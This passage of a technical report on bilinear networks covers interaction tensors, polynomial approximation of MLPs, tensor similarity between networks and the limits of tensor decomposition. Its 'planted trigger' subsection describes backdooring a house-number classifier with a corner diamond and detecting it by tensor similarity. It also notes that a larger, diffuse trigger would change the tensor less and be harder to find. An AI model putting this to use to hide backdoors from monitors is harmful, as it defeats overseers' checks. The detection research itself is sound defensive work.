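and standard SwiGLU layers use β = 1. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always ½, so the function is simply z/2. The layer is then bilinear, and D can absorb the factor of ½. In between, the bend straightens gradually. An input of −2 gives −0.24 at β = 1, −0.54 at β = 0.5 and −1 at β = 0.

They tried this on TinyLlama-1.1B, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model trained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered β steadily to zero over 120 million tokens of web text while training continued, so that the weights could adapt. They then trained the bilinear version on another 280 million tokens. Because the web text differed from TinyLlama's original training data, they gave a second copy the same additional training with β left at 1 as a comparison.

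At the end, the converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher than the copy's (about 5% less probability for the correct token), and the gap was still shrinking. The conversion used 400 million tokens in total, about 0.013% of the original training, on a single graphics processor and with the only schedule tried, so a longer or better-planned conversion would probably do better. The result contradicts *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, which describes training from scratch as the only way to obtain a bilinear model.

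The conversion covers only the MLPs. TinyLlama keeps its softmax attention and its normalisation, so each MLP has an interaction tensor but the whole model does not. The tensors are also exact only for the converted model. Fine-tuning may have kept the original computations or replaced some of them with others that predict text almost as well, and a small difference in loss doesn't show which happened. Pearce and colleagues report the loss but no decomposition of the converted layers.

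### Approximating an ordinary layer with a polynomial

Leaving the network unchanged avoids that doubt, but the resulting polynomial is only approximate. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derived formulas for the polynomial that approximates an MLP or gated layer with the smallest average squared error. They averaged over Gaussian inputs because a Gaussian assumes the least about the data once the mean and covariance are given. They also extended the formulas to mixtures of Gaussians, such as one Gaussian for each class of image.

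Gaussian inputs make the calculation possible. Each hidden unit applies its activation function φ to a weighted sum of the inputs, and a weighted sum of Gaussian inputs is also Gaussian. Averages over hundreds of inputs therefore reduce to averages over a single Gaussian variable, and these have exact formulas for common activation functions.

The quadratic part of the answer has a familiar form. For inputs with mean 0 and variance 1 that are independent of one another, an ordinary layer Dφ(Wx) gets the approximate tensor

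T(i, j, k) = Σₕ cₕ D(i, h) W(h, j) W(h, k),

where cₕ is half the average second derivative of φ at unit h. This is the tensor of a bilinear layer with L = R = W and one extra number per hidden unit. The full approximation adds linear and constant terms, and eigenvectors can be computed from the tensor as usual.

A single ReLU unit shows how good the fit can be. If its input z is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the best quadratic is

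ReLU(z) ≈ 0.199 + 0.5z + 0.199z².

For standard normal z, the best quadratic approximation to ReLU(z) explains 96.7% of the variance in the output, compared with 73% for the best straight line. It is inaccurate far from typical inputs, giving 25 instead of 10 at z = 10, and 15 instead of 0 at z = −10. The fit also depends on where the ReLU bends. The unit ReLU(z − 2) is active for only 2.3% of inputs, and the best quadratic explains 35% of its variance. A layer in which most units are rarely active could therefore be much harder to approximate.

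For the gated SwiGLU unit Swish(a)·b, with a and b independent and Gaussian, the best quadratic approximation is 0.5ab + 0.21b, which explains about 82% of the variance. Converting the unit to a bilinear one by setting Swish's β to zero leaves exactly the first term and removes the second, which is one reason why the weights need time to adapt.

Belrose and Rigg tested their method on an MNIST classifier with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. At the end of training, the quadratic approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. To get this approximation, they started from the closed-form solution for standard Gaussian inputs and improved it by ordinary training, because solving the quadratic case for a mixture of Gaussians took too much computation. They measured the error on artificial samples from a mixture with the same class means and covariances as the real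 images. Such samples are hard to tell from real digits by eye, which makes MNIST an unusually favourable case.

During training, the error of the linear approximation began to rise steeply between steps 500 and 1,000 and kept rising until about step 4,000, while the error of the quadratic approximation stayed nearly constant. Belrose and Rigg interpret this as a phase in which the network learns to use products of pairs of pixels. The top eigenvector for the digit 3 was easiest to recognise between about steps 4,000 and 16,000, after which the network began to overfit.

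An SVD of the linear approximation gave its strongest input directions, which were then removed from the test images. Removing four directions brought the ReLU network's accuracy below 50%, and removing all ten brought it close to chance, although a person could still read the digits. This is causal evidence that the original network uses what the approximation captured, but it covers only the linear part, not the quadratic part that an interaction tensor describes.

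## How can two networks be compared by their tensors?

Two networks may need comparing when one is a truncated, converted or further trained version of the other, when one is a polynomial approximation of the other, or when two training runs may have learned the same thing. Comparing their weights or outputs can give the wrong answer. For bilinear networks, the cosine between the two interaction tensors avoids some of these errors.

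### Why weights and outputs mislead

Many different sets of weights compute the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the weight changes that preserve a network's function. For example, renumbering the hidden units, along with the weights attached to them, changes the matrices but not the output. In a bilinear layer, doubling a row of L and halving the matching row of R also leaves the output unchanged.

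Swapping the two hidden units of the two-input example network gives

L = R = [[1, −1], [1, 1]], D = [[−1/4, 1/4], [1/2, 1/2]].

The network still computes x₁x₂ and x₁² + x₂². But if we lay the entries of the old and new L end to end, their dot product is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, so comparing L alone gives zero similarity between two networks that compute the same function.

Matching up the units before comparing them would undo a swap, but not every change. Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks*, point out that a network whose single output is a weighted sum of squares always has further freedom. For instance,

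x₁² + x₂² = (0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂)² + (0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂)²,

and no renumbering or rescaling turns one pair of hidden units into the other.

Comparing outputs avoids this problem, since it doesn't matter how the weights are arranged. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) reviews measures that compare either outputs or the activations of middle layers. Both kinds need a fixed set of inputs, and the survey describes each as only a partial view.

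Even all 70,000 MNIST images are too few to distinguish every quadratic function of the pixels from every other. A quadratic function of 784 pixels has 307,720 coefficients, one for each distinct pair of pixels (including each pixel with itself). A result of Arjevani and colleagues implies that a set of images is enough to distinguish all such functions only if no non-zero quadratic function is zero on every image, which requires at least as many images as coefficients. One can therefore add a non-zero quadratic function to a digit classifier without changing its output on any MNIST image.

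### The cosine between two tensors

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues wanted a measure that needs no dataset, ignores changes of weights that don't affect the function, and stays cheap for large networks. Their tensor similarity is the cosine between two symmetrised tensors T and T′,

sim(T, T′) = ⟨T, T′⟩ / (|T||T′|),

where ⟨T, T′⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and |T| is the square root of ⟨T, T⟩. Computing T sums over the hidden units, so their order and scale have no effect.

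To see when the similarity is 1, scale both tensors to length one and square their difference:

|T/|T| − T′/|T′||² = 2 − 2 sim(T, T′).

The left side is zero only if the scaled tensors agree in every entry. The similarity is therefore 1 exactly when T is a positive multiple of T′. A symmetrised tensor and its function determine each other, so this is equivalent to one network's function being a positive multiple of the other's. Without symmetrisation, hidden units that compute x₁·x₂ and x₂·x₁ would have a similarity of 0.

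Two networks whose tensors are equal up to a positive factor can still predict different probabilities. Doubling every logit, for example, keeps the similarity at 1 but makes a classifier more confident. Conversely, the logits (x₁², 0) and (0, −x₁²) give the same probabilities for every input, yet their tensors have a similarity of 0. Subtracting the mean slice from each tensor before comparing them solves the second problem, because both pairs of logits become (½x₁², −½x₁²).

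Each input and output must also mean the same thing in both networks. This holds for two classifiers that map pixels to digits, but not for the middle layers of two separately trained language models, because their residual streams may be rotated relative to each other.

### The average over Gaussian inputs

Values below 1 are easier to interpret if we relate them to the networks' outputs. Take one quadratic output from each network, xᵀAx and xᵀBx, with A and B symmetric. Let the entries of x be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean of the product of the outputs is

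E[(xᵀAx)(xᵀBx)] = Σ Aⱼₖ Bₚ_q E[xⱼxₖxₚx_q],

where E stands for the mean and the sum runs over all four indices. The mean on the right depends only on which indices are equal:

- If all four are equal, it is the mean of x⁴, which is 3.
- If they form two different pairs, it is 1.
- Otherwise some variable occurs an odd number of times, and the mean is 0.

All of these cases follow from counting the ways to split the four indices into two pairs of equal indices. The possible pairings are (jk)(pq), (jp)(kq) and (jq)(kp). The pairing (jk)(pq) sets k = j and q = p, which leaves Σⱼ Aⱼⱼ Σₚ Bₚₚ. This is tr A tr B, where the trace tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Each of the other pairings leaves Σⱼ Σₖ AⱼₖBⱼₖ, which equals tr(AB). Altogether,

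E[(xᵀAx)(xᵀBx)] = 2 tr(AB) + tr A tr B.

For a network with several outputs, we sum this over the outputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues derive the version for polynomials of any degree and use it in place of ⟨T, T′⟩ to define a Gaussian form of tensor similarity.

In the example network, x₁x₂ has the matrix A = [[0, 1/2], [1/2, 0]], so tr(A²) = 1/2 and tr A = 0. Its squared Gaussian norm is 2·(1/2) + 0² = 1. The matrix for x₁² + x₂² is the identity, so its squared Gaussian norm is 2·2 + 2² = 8. The squared entrywise norms are 1/2 and 2. The second output therefore counts eight times as much as the first under the Gaussian norm, and four times as much under the entrywise norm.

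The two versions differ because of the outputs' averages. The mean of xᵀAx is tr A, so tr A tr B is the product of the two means, and the remaining 2 tr(AB) is the covariance. For single quadratic outputs without biases, the plain cosine is therefore the correlation between the outputs over Gaussian inputs. The Gaussian version also gives credit for having similar averages:

| Functions compared | Plain | Gaussian |
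|---|---|---|
| Example network and a copy without its first output | 0.894 | 0.943 |
| x₁² and x₂² | 0 | 0.333 |
| Sum of squares over the top half of a 784-pixel image, and over the bottom half | 0 | 0.995 |

The functions in the last row share no pixels, but their outputs are nearly always similar on Gaussian inputs because each sum stays fairly close to 392.

For a single layer, both versions equal 1 for the same pairs of networks, so the choice affects only scores below 1. It isn't clear which version produced the experimental results below. The main text of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describes the Gaussian version, but the algorithm in their appendix has no trace terms and, as printed, computes the plain one.

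Biases need a small change to the formula, because the appended 1 is a constant and not a Gaussian variable. If the outputs are xᵀAx + a·x + α and xᵀBx + b·x + β, the mean of their product is

2 tr(AB) + (tr A + α)(tr B + β) + a·b.

All of this can be computed without storing T. The trace of slice i is Σₕ Dᵢₕ(lₕ·rₕ), and the entrywise part comes from products of the two networks' weight matrices, as in the earlier Gram calculation.

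### Images and text are not Gaussian

A Gaussian input looks like static. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so a fine checkerboard pattern almost never appears. In static, that pattern is as strong on average as any smooth one. Two classifiers that differ only in how they respond to checkerboards would therefore treat photographs alike but still have a similarity below 1. Text is even further from Gaussian, since each token enters a language model as one of a fixed list of vectors. Tensor similarity is therefore well suited to finding hidden responses to strange inputs, but less suited to checking whether two models agree in ordinary use.

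Arjevani and colleagues give the formula for other distributions with independent entries of mean 0. When the variance is 1, it adds the term (μ₄ − 3) Σⱼ AⱼⱼBⱼⱼ to the Gaussian formula, where μ₄ is the mean of x⁴. If every input is 1 or −1 with equal probability, then μ₄ = 1, and the similarity of x₁² and x₂² rises from 1/3 to 1 because both functions always return 1. They found that training small quadratic networks to imitate one another works very differently on most other distributions than on Gaussian data, and they warn against basing theory only on the Gaussian case.

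Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested how much the distribution matters on a toy task, finding the position of the second-largest of four numbers. They trained five small bilinear networks on each of nine distributions and compared tensor similarity with the cosine similarity of the outputs on that distribution. The two measures correlated above 0.9 for eight distributions but only at 0.61 for the ninth, where the last number was always −10. Networks trained on it learn never to choose the last position, so many of their weights hardly affect the answer but still contribute to the tensor.

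These results are encouraging, but each input had only four numbers, far fewer than an image has. The networks also got no more than about half the answers right on six of the distributions, because a bilinear layer without biases gives the same output for x and −x.

To match real data more closely, the inputs can be modelled as Gaussian with covariance matrix C. The formula then becomes 2 tr(ACBC) + tr(AC) tr(BC), which gives less weight to patterns that are rare in the data. However, the comparison then depends on a dataset again, and it would hide a response to pixels that hardly vary in that dataset.

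### Adding and removing a digit

For their main experiments on images, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a classifier with one bilinear layer on greyscale SVHN house numbers. They started with the digits 0 to 4 and added one digit at each stage until the classifier was training on all ten. They then ran a control stage with no change to the digits, a stage without 9s, and a stage with the 9s back. Each stage lasted 20 epochs and reached a validation accuracy of 83–85%.

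Tensor similarity clearly separated the checkpoints trained with 9s from those trained without them. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a standard similarity measure, separated them much less clearly when applied to the logits, as did the cosine between raw weights. After the 9s were removed, the tensor slice for the digit 9 resembled the slice from the stages before the network had seen any 9s, and it was nearly perpendicular to the slice from every stage with 9s. The control stage grouped with the other stages that included 9s, so restarting the training schedule doesn't explain the separation.

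Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an ability it learned earlier when it trains on something else. The slices may be similar for a simpler reason. When 9 is never the right answer, training lowers the score for 9 on every picture, whether or not the network had learned to recognize 9s before.

Successive checkpoints of one network keep their hidden units in the same order, so their raw weights are easier to compare than those of separate networks. To remove that advantage, the researchers trained another network from a different random start on a different part of the data. They then subtracted the tensor it had before learning 9 from the tensor it had afterwards. The first network's similarity to this difference was higher once it had learned 9, dropped when the 9s disappeared and recovered when they returned. So the tensor can be used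 to match a change in one network with the same change in another.

### A planted trigger

The black-diamond experiment from the start of this report used the same kind of classifier. During further training, 10% of the pictures had a small diamond in the upper right corner and the label 9. Afterwards the network classified 96% of pictures with the diamond as 9, while its accuracy on clean pictures was 85% in training and 81% in testing.

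To measure how sharply each method separates the checkpoints before and after this stage, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues took the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side and subtracted the average similarity between checkpoints on opposite sides:

| What they compared | Contrast |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean pictures | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor | 0.24 |
| Tensor slice for the digit 9 | 0.43 |
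| Outputs on stamped pictures | 0.62 |

Outputs on stamped pictures give the largest contrast, but comparing them requires already knowing the trigger. Someone who doesn't know the trigger can still compare slices, since a classifier has only ten to check. The difference between 0.15 and 0.24 is harder to judge, because the measures may not spread their values over the same range. Any further training changes the tensor somewhat, so the contrast after the same amount of training on clean pictures would be a useful baseline. The method also needs a trusted earlier checkpoint, and either a planted trigger or a harmless new skill could cause a drop in similarity.

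The size of the trigger probably matters too. A small patch has to outweigh the evidence from the rest of the picture, so training must give its few pixels large weights. Suppose the trigger adds a pattern t to the picture and the network detects it with a term λ(v·x)², where v is a unit vector along t. On its own, the pattern raises the score by λ|t|², and the new term changes the tensor by an amount of norm λ. A trigger with the same contrast but 50 times as many pixels has 50 times the |t|², so it could raise the score equally with a λ that is 50 times smaller. The change to the tensor would then also be 50 times smaller, which would make it harder to find.

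### Changes that accuracy does not show

In the modular addition network, the similarities between checkpoints form three blocks: the random start, memorisation and the final solution. The tensor kept changing after the jump in validation accuracy. Some of that change may have been in the weights that no valid sum uses, but not all of it was, because the frequencies and the loss also changed.

The largest experiment used a two-layer language model with bilinear attention, no MLPs and about 2.9 million parameters. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained it on about 3.9 billion tokens from The Pile, a public collection of text, and saved 101 checkpoints, most of them early in training. The model's skill at completing common short sequences of tokens kept changing for most of the run. Existing measures, such as logit similarity on real text, separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest,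 while tensor similarity divided the checkpoints into several blocks with sharp boundaries.

These boundaries are hard to interpret because the guarantee is weaker for deep networks. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues symmetrise each layer separately, so equal functions can have different tensors, although equal tensors still imply equal functions. An extreme case is the pair of networks from the discussion of depth that both compute (x₁² + x₂²)². One has the identity matrix I in its first layer, and the other has A = [[1, 0], [0, −1]] for x₁² − x₂² and B = [[0, 1], [1, 0]] for 2x₁x₂. The plain inner product of the two full tensors is (tr(IA))² + (tr(IB))² = 0, so their similarity is 0 even though the networks agree on every input. An exact Gaussian average would give 1, since it depends only on the outputs, but it also pairs inputs from different branches of the tree, which the layer-by-layer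 recursion leaves out.

A sharp boundary in the language model could therefore reflect a change in how its layers divide the computation or a change in what the model computes. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues did not determine what changed at the boundaries. They also compared logits on random Gaussian inputs, and in theory this comparison should agree with the Gaussian form of tensor similarity. If it did not show the blocks either, the reason could be layerwise symmetrisation or sampling error. Sampling error is possible because two layers of bilinear attention form a polynomial of degree 25, and a few unusually large inputs can dominate its average.

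Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say the main limitation is that the method applies only to multilinear models, such as bilinear networks. They argue that these models would still be useful for testing interpretability methods even if they never matched ordinary models. They also acknowledge that their experiments demonstrate detection better than attribution, since the slice for 9 shows which output is affected but not which components cause the change. They suggest computing the similarity of individual paths through a deep model as the next step.

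## What about the algorithm cannot be read from the tensor?

Two bilinear layers with the same symmetrised tensor compute the same function, but they may compute it in different ways. The tensor also does not record which inputs occur in practice or what they stand for.

### Which products the network formed

The two-input example network has the hidden units (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)², and it returns x₁x₂ and x₁² + x₂². Another network gets the same outputs from three hidden units, x₁·x₂, x₁·x₁ and x₂·x₂. Its weights are

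L = [[1, 0], [1, 0], [0, 1]], R = [[0, 1], [1, 0], [0, 1]], D = [[1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 1]].

The two networks share no hidden units, but their symmetrised slices are identical: [[0, 1/2], [1/2, 0]] for the first output and the identity matrix for the second. T therefore doesn't show which products a network formed, or how many.

Skipping the symmetrisation separates these two networks, but it is not a reliable way to tell networks apart. Without it, the three-unit network's first slice is [[0, 1], [0, 0]], and its output unfolding has singular values 1.414 and 1, compared with 1.414 and 0.707 for the two-unit network. If we replace the x₁·x₂ unit with two units, one computing half of x₁·x₂ and the other half of x₂·x₁, the second singular value falls to 0.707, although the network now has four units and resembles the two-unit network even less.

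Knowing the number of units doesn't settle the matter either. Since

x₁² + x₂² = (x₁ + x₂)² − 2x₁x₂,

a network with the two units x₁·x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)² also computes both outputs. Alternatives like this are unusually common with two inputs, because every quadratic function of two variables that takes both signs is a product of two linear ones. With more inputs, most quadratic functions are not.

Anyone with the weights can read the products from L and R. The products matter when someone wants to change the network. Removing the unit x₁·x₁ from the three-unit network turns the second output into x₂² and leaves the first unchanged. In the original network, removing either unit changes both outputs. T determines both networks' outputs for any input, but not the effect of removing a unit.

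### Patterns that are not perpendicular

The SVD and the eigendecomposition each give a single answer, apart from signs and repeated values, because they require perpendicular directions. Without that requirement, a matrix can usually be split into simple pieces in many ways, as *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) explains. A network's own patterns need not be perpendicular, so these decompositions may not recover them.

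Suppose two hidden units detect the patterns a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart, and the first output is

y₁ = (a·x)² + (b·x)².

Its interaction matrix is T₁ = [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]], with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. Neither eigenvector is a pattern that the network detects. The first points along (2, 1), halfway between a and b, and the second along (1, −2), the direction of their difference.

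A second output can resolve this if it combines the units in different proportions. Let

y₂ = (a·x)² + 2(b·x)²,

so that T₂ = [[1.72, 0.96], [0.96, 1.28]]. Multiplying T₂ by the inverse of T₁ gives

T₂T₁⁻¹ = [[1, 0.75], [0, 2]].

This matrix leaves a unchanged and doubles b, so the two patterns are its eigenvectors. They don't have to be perpendicular because the matrix is not symmetric. The eigenvalues 1 and 2 are the ratios of each unit's weights in the two outputs. Many sets of patterns could produce either slice alone, but only one set could produce both.

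Kruskal's theorem, from the 1970s, gives a general condition for this. It uses the k-rank of a list of vectors, which is the largest number k such that every k vectors in the list are linearly independent. For a layer with H hidden units, let k_D, k_L and k_R be the k-ranks of the columns of D, the rows of L and the rows of R. In the form that *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) proves, the theorem requires

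k_D + k_L + k_R ≥ 2H + 2.

If this holds, the tensor's CP rank is H, and the layer's outer products are the only set of H outer products that sum to the tensor, apart from their order and the scaling of the vectors within each one. In the example, all three k-ranks are 2, so both sides equal 6.

The theorem applies to the function only when L = R. If L and R differ, it applies to the tensor before symmetrisation, which the function doesn't determine. So the network with the units x₁·x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)² doesn't contradict the theorem. Symmetrising splits x₁·x₂ into two outer products, giving three in total.

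With a single output and two or more units, the condition always fails, because the columns of D are single numbers and k_D is at most 1. *Kruskal's theorem* (2009) notes that every k-rank must be at least 2 for the decomposition to be unique. So an interaction matrix for one output doesn't determine the network's patterns, and the eigendecomposition gives a definite answer only because it requires them to be perpendicular.

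Having too many hidden units can also break the condition. With random weights, each k-rank equals the number of hidden units or the number of dimensions, whichever is smaller. For a layer with d inputs, n outputs and at least max(d, n) hidden units, the condition then holds up to H = (n + 2d − 2)/2 hidden units, which is 1.5d − 1 when n = d.

| Layer | Inputs | Outputs | Hidden units | Most units the condition allows |
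|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier of Pearce and colleagues | 512 | 10 | 512 | 516 |
| House-number classifier of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues | 128 | 10 | 256 | 132 |
| Story model of Pearce and colleagues | 512 | 512 | 2,048 | 767 |

These limits are optimistic, because trained weights are not random and a single pair of parallel rows in L lowers k_L to 1. The circle method for modular addition fails the condition even with few units. The input waves of its three units for one frequency all lie in one plane, so each k-rank is at most 2 and the sum is at most 6, while the condition requires 8. The decomposition is in fact not unique, since shifting all three phases by ten degrees gives the same tensor.

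Kruskal's condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary, as *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) points out. *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) proves uniqueness in some cases that the condition doesn't cover. The story model's layer has 3.1 million weights and its tensor has 134 million entries, so its factors may well be unique even though Kruskal's theorem doesn't guarantee it.

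Finding the factors from the tensor would still be hard. According to *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors*, almost all tensor problems are NP-hard in the worst case, though decomposition is usually feasible when the rank is much lower than the size of the modes. In the story model, the number of hidden units is four times the size of each mode. Pearce and colleagues suggest applying sparse dictionary learning, the approach behind sparse autoencoders, directly to the tensor. The directions would then not need to be perpendicular, but sparsity would be another assumption about what the network's patterns look like.

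### Inputs that never occur

T gives the response to every possible input, so a large entry may concern inputs that the network never receives. Suppose x₁ and x₂ in the example network are always either 1 or −1. Then the output x₁² + x₂² is always 2, even though its slice has the larger singular value, 1.414. Only the weaker output, x₁x₂, varies with the input. It is 1 when the signs match and −1 when they differ.

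A constant output can still be useful to the network. A layer without biases has no other source of constants, so on ±1 inputs it could use −½(x₁² + x₂²) as a threshold of −1. Pearce and colleagues' hidden-target classifier did something similar when trained without biases. A reader who looked only at the tensor would mistake the −1 threshold for a strong detector of something in the input.

Overlapping features in a language model cause a related problem. Suppose a hidden unit computes (f₁·x)² and a second feature direction f₂ has a cosine of 0.5 with f₁. If the input is z₁f₁ + z₂f₂, the unit returns

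z₁² + z₁z₂ + 0.25z₂².

The last two terms are real weights in the layer, but they may be side effects of representing many features in few dimensions. If feature 2 is rarely active, they hardly matter. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, describe such interference weights as a central obstacle to explaining a model as a whole. They studied attribution graphs, which explain a model's behaviour on one example at a time, mainly to avoid these weights.

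### Reweighting the tensor by the data

The obvious remedy is to give more weight to input directions that vary a lot in the data. Let C be the matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the average of xⱼxₖ over the dataset. This is the covariance matrix if every input has mean zero. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* describes a standard change of coordinates called whitening, which makes the data equally spread out in every direction. To apply it to a bilinear layer, find a square matrix F with FFᵀ = C and write x = Fz. The average of zzᵀ is then the identity matrix, and

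xᵀQx = zᵀ(FᵀQF)z.

Replacing every slice Tᵢ by FᵀTᵢF therefore gives the tensor in the new coordinates, and the SVD and eigendecomposition work as before.

Each eigenvalue is now the average contribution of its term to the output, because (w·z)² averages 1 over the dataset for any vector w of length one. For example, if the output is x₁² + 4x₂² and the inputs are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variances of 1 and 0.01, the original eigenvalues of 1 and 4 rank x₂ first. Reweighting changes them to 1 and 0.04, so x₁ comes first.

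The eigenvectors also change, and as patterns in x they are no longer perpendicular. Instead, the product of an input's dot products with two different patterns averages to zero over the data. Computing these patterns requires inverting F, which is numerically unstable when the data hardly vary in some directions, such as pixels at the edge of an image. Those directions are usually dropped first.

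As with the covariance-weighted similarity score, the result then depends on a dataset and may hide overfitting or a planted trigger. Comparing the weighted and unweighted tensors would be more useful than using either alone, since a direction that is strong only in the unweighted tensor is a good place to look for these problems.

Reweighting by C doesn't help with the ±1 inputs at all. If the two signs are independent and equally likely, C is the identity matrix and the tensor stays the same. C contains averages of two inputs multiplied together, but how much a quadratic output varies depends on averages of four. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues include these fourth-order averages in a general version of tensor similarity that works for any input distribution. To remove constant outputs as well, we can subtract the product of the averages of each pair:

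M(jk, pq) = E[xⱼxₖxₚx_q] − E[xⱼxₖ]E[xₚx_q].

For the ±1 inputs, the output unfolding from earlier gives T₍₁₎MT₍₁₎ᵀ = [[1, 0], [0, 0]], so x₁x₂ correctly has a variance of 1 and x₁² + x₂² a variance of 0.

For a layer with 512 inputs, M has about 17 billion entries, even if we list each pair of inputs only once. We don't need to build it, because T₍₁₎MT₍₁₎ᵀ is the covariance matrix of the outputs, which we can measure by running the layer on the dataset. But this makes the exact correction an activation-based method.

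### What a direction stands for

A layer that computes x₁x₂ has the same tensor whether its inputs are a price and a quantity or a speed and a time. The meanings of the inputs have to come from outside the layer, for instance from pixels, tokens or the labels of SAE features.

Pearce and colleagues also acknowledge that an eigenvector may not represent a single concept. The eigenvector (2, 1) above, for example, responds strongly to both a and b, so naming it after either pattern would be wrong. Even a complete set of labelled inputs would not solve this problem, because the eigendecomposition minimises cross terms, and the resulting eigenvectors need not match the concepts people use.

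### Two views of what an algorithm is

The importance of the missing information depends on what counts as an algorithm. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues hold that a comparison of mechanisms should ignore weight changes that don't alter the function. They think it should not matter whether one neuron or many implement a mechanism, or whether it is in one layer or several. They grant that it is a philosophical question when two systems are truly equal. If they are right, the symmetrised tensor of a single layer leaves out nothing about that layer's algorithm.

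*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) starts from the opposite intuition, that programs with identical outputs can be different algorithms. One program may sort a list by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items, and another by sorting each half and merging the results. Both return the same list, but programmers regard them as different algorithms because they take different steps.

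Deep bilinear networks make the steps easier to see. To compute the product of four inputs, one two-layer network could use

(x₁x₂)(x₃x₄),

and another could use

(x₁x₃)(x₂x₄).

Two networks can compute the same function but multiply different pairs of inputs first. Averaging the fifth-order tensor over all orderings of the four inputs gives the same result for both, so the average doesn't show which pairs each network multiplied first, though the separate layer tensors do.

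Layer tensors also contain arbitrary choices, because we can multiply the output of one layer by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the next. But no such matrix turns x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ into x₁x₃ and x₂x₄, so these two networks differ by more than a choice of coordinates. They also respond differently when we change the values between the layers. If we set x₁x₂ to 1 in the first network, it returns x₃x₄. If we set either middle value to 1 in the second network, it returns the other one, which is x₁x₃ or x₂x₄.

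### Many explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested whether the usual criteria in mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation. They call an explanation identifiable if the criteria do. Their main example was an ordinary MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR. It was small enough to list the possible explanations and check each one.

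Méloux and colleagues tried two common approaches to explaining a network that computes XOR. The first starts by looking for a circuit, a subset of neurons and connections that can do the task by itself. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, and they could assign logic gates to each circuit's neurons in 535.8 ways on average. The second starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for neurons that respond to interventions just as the algorithm's variables do. They tested two algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, with 159 mappings between variables and neurons in total.

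Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but no network in the size experiment had exactly one circuit explanation. These were all toy problems, and large models may not have the same difficulty. Still, in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

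The networks were not bilinear, but XOR is easy to write for a bilinear layer with biases. With inputs of 0 and 1, "OR but not AND" becomes

(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂) − x₁x₂,

and "one without the other, or the other without the one" becomes

x₁(1 − x₂) + x₂(1 − x₁).

Both recipes multiply out to x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, so bilinear networks that follow them have the same symmetrised tensor, although their hidden units act as different gates. For the input (1, 1), the AND unit in the first network is active, but both products in the second network are 0.

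T can distinguish networks that have the same truth table but differ on other inputs. For example, (x₁ − x₂)² also computes XOR on all four inputs, but it has a different tensor because x₁² equals x₁ only when x₁ is 0 or 1. At (½, ½) it returns 0, while the formula above returns ½. Computing T removes the need to search for a description of the function, but it doesn't help to choose between two sets of gates that compute the same polynomial.

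Méloux and colleagues don't require an explanation to be unique. They mention classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions use different quantities but make the same predictions. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the system. T meets this standard for changes to a layer's input, but not for changes to its hidden units. For those who want a unique explanation, Méloux and colleagues recommend stricter criteria, such as requiring it to account for every internal state of the network. T alone cannot meet that requirement, because it has no index for the hidden units.

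### An imitation that works differently

Olah is concerned about explanations that reproduce a model's outputs by a different method from the model's own. His example is the transcoder, a network that learns to imitate a layer while using only a few features at a time. The layer he chose computes the absolute value of each input as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). He then made the input p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) account for 5% of the training data.

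The transcoder learned a feature that recognises p and outputs it whole, but the layer has no such feature because it handles each input separately. The shortcut lets the transcoder avoid using three features at once, which training penalises. Olah calls his note very preliminary, but the example shows that an imitation can be accurate on its training data and still work differently from the original.

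In a bilinear version of this example, T would reveal the difference. Let the layer square each input, and let the imitation be a single hidden unit that outputs p(p·x)²/9. Both return p when the input is p. The layer's slice for the first output has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, but the imitation's slice has 1/9 in each entry of the top left 3 × 3 block. With ten inputs, the cosine between the full tensors is only 0.18, and it shrinks as inputs are added. The tensors differ because the functions differ on other inputs. For the input (1, 0, 0, …), the layer returns 1 in the first position, and the imitation returns 1/9 in each of the first three.

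Olah's own remedy was to train the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. This removed the memorised feature but left some of the others slightly inaccurate. He argues that the Jacobian is a natural substitute for the weights, which have no canonical form. In a bilinear layer, knowing the Jacobian at every input is equivalent to knowing T, because the entries of T are half the second derivatives.

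Like T, the Jacobian cannot distinguish two networks that compute exactly the same function by different steps. Two functions with the same Jacobian everywhere differ by at most a constant, so comparing Jacobians can catch an imitation that fails away from the training data.

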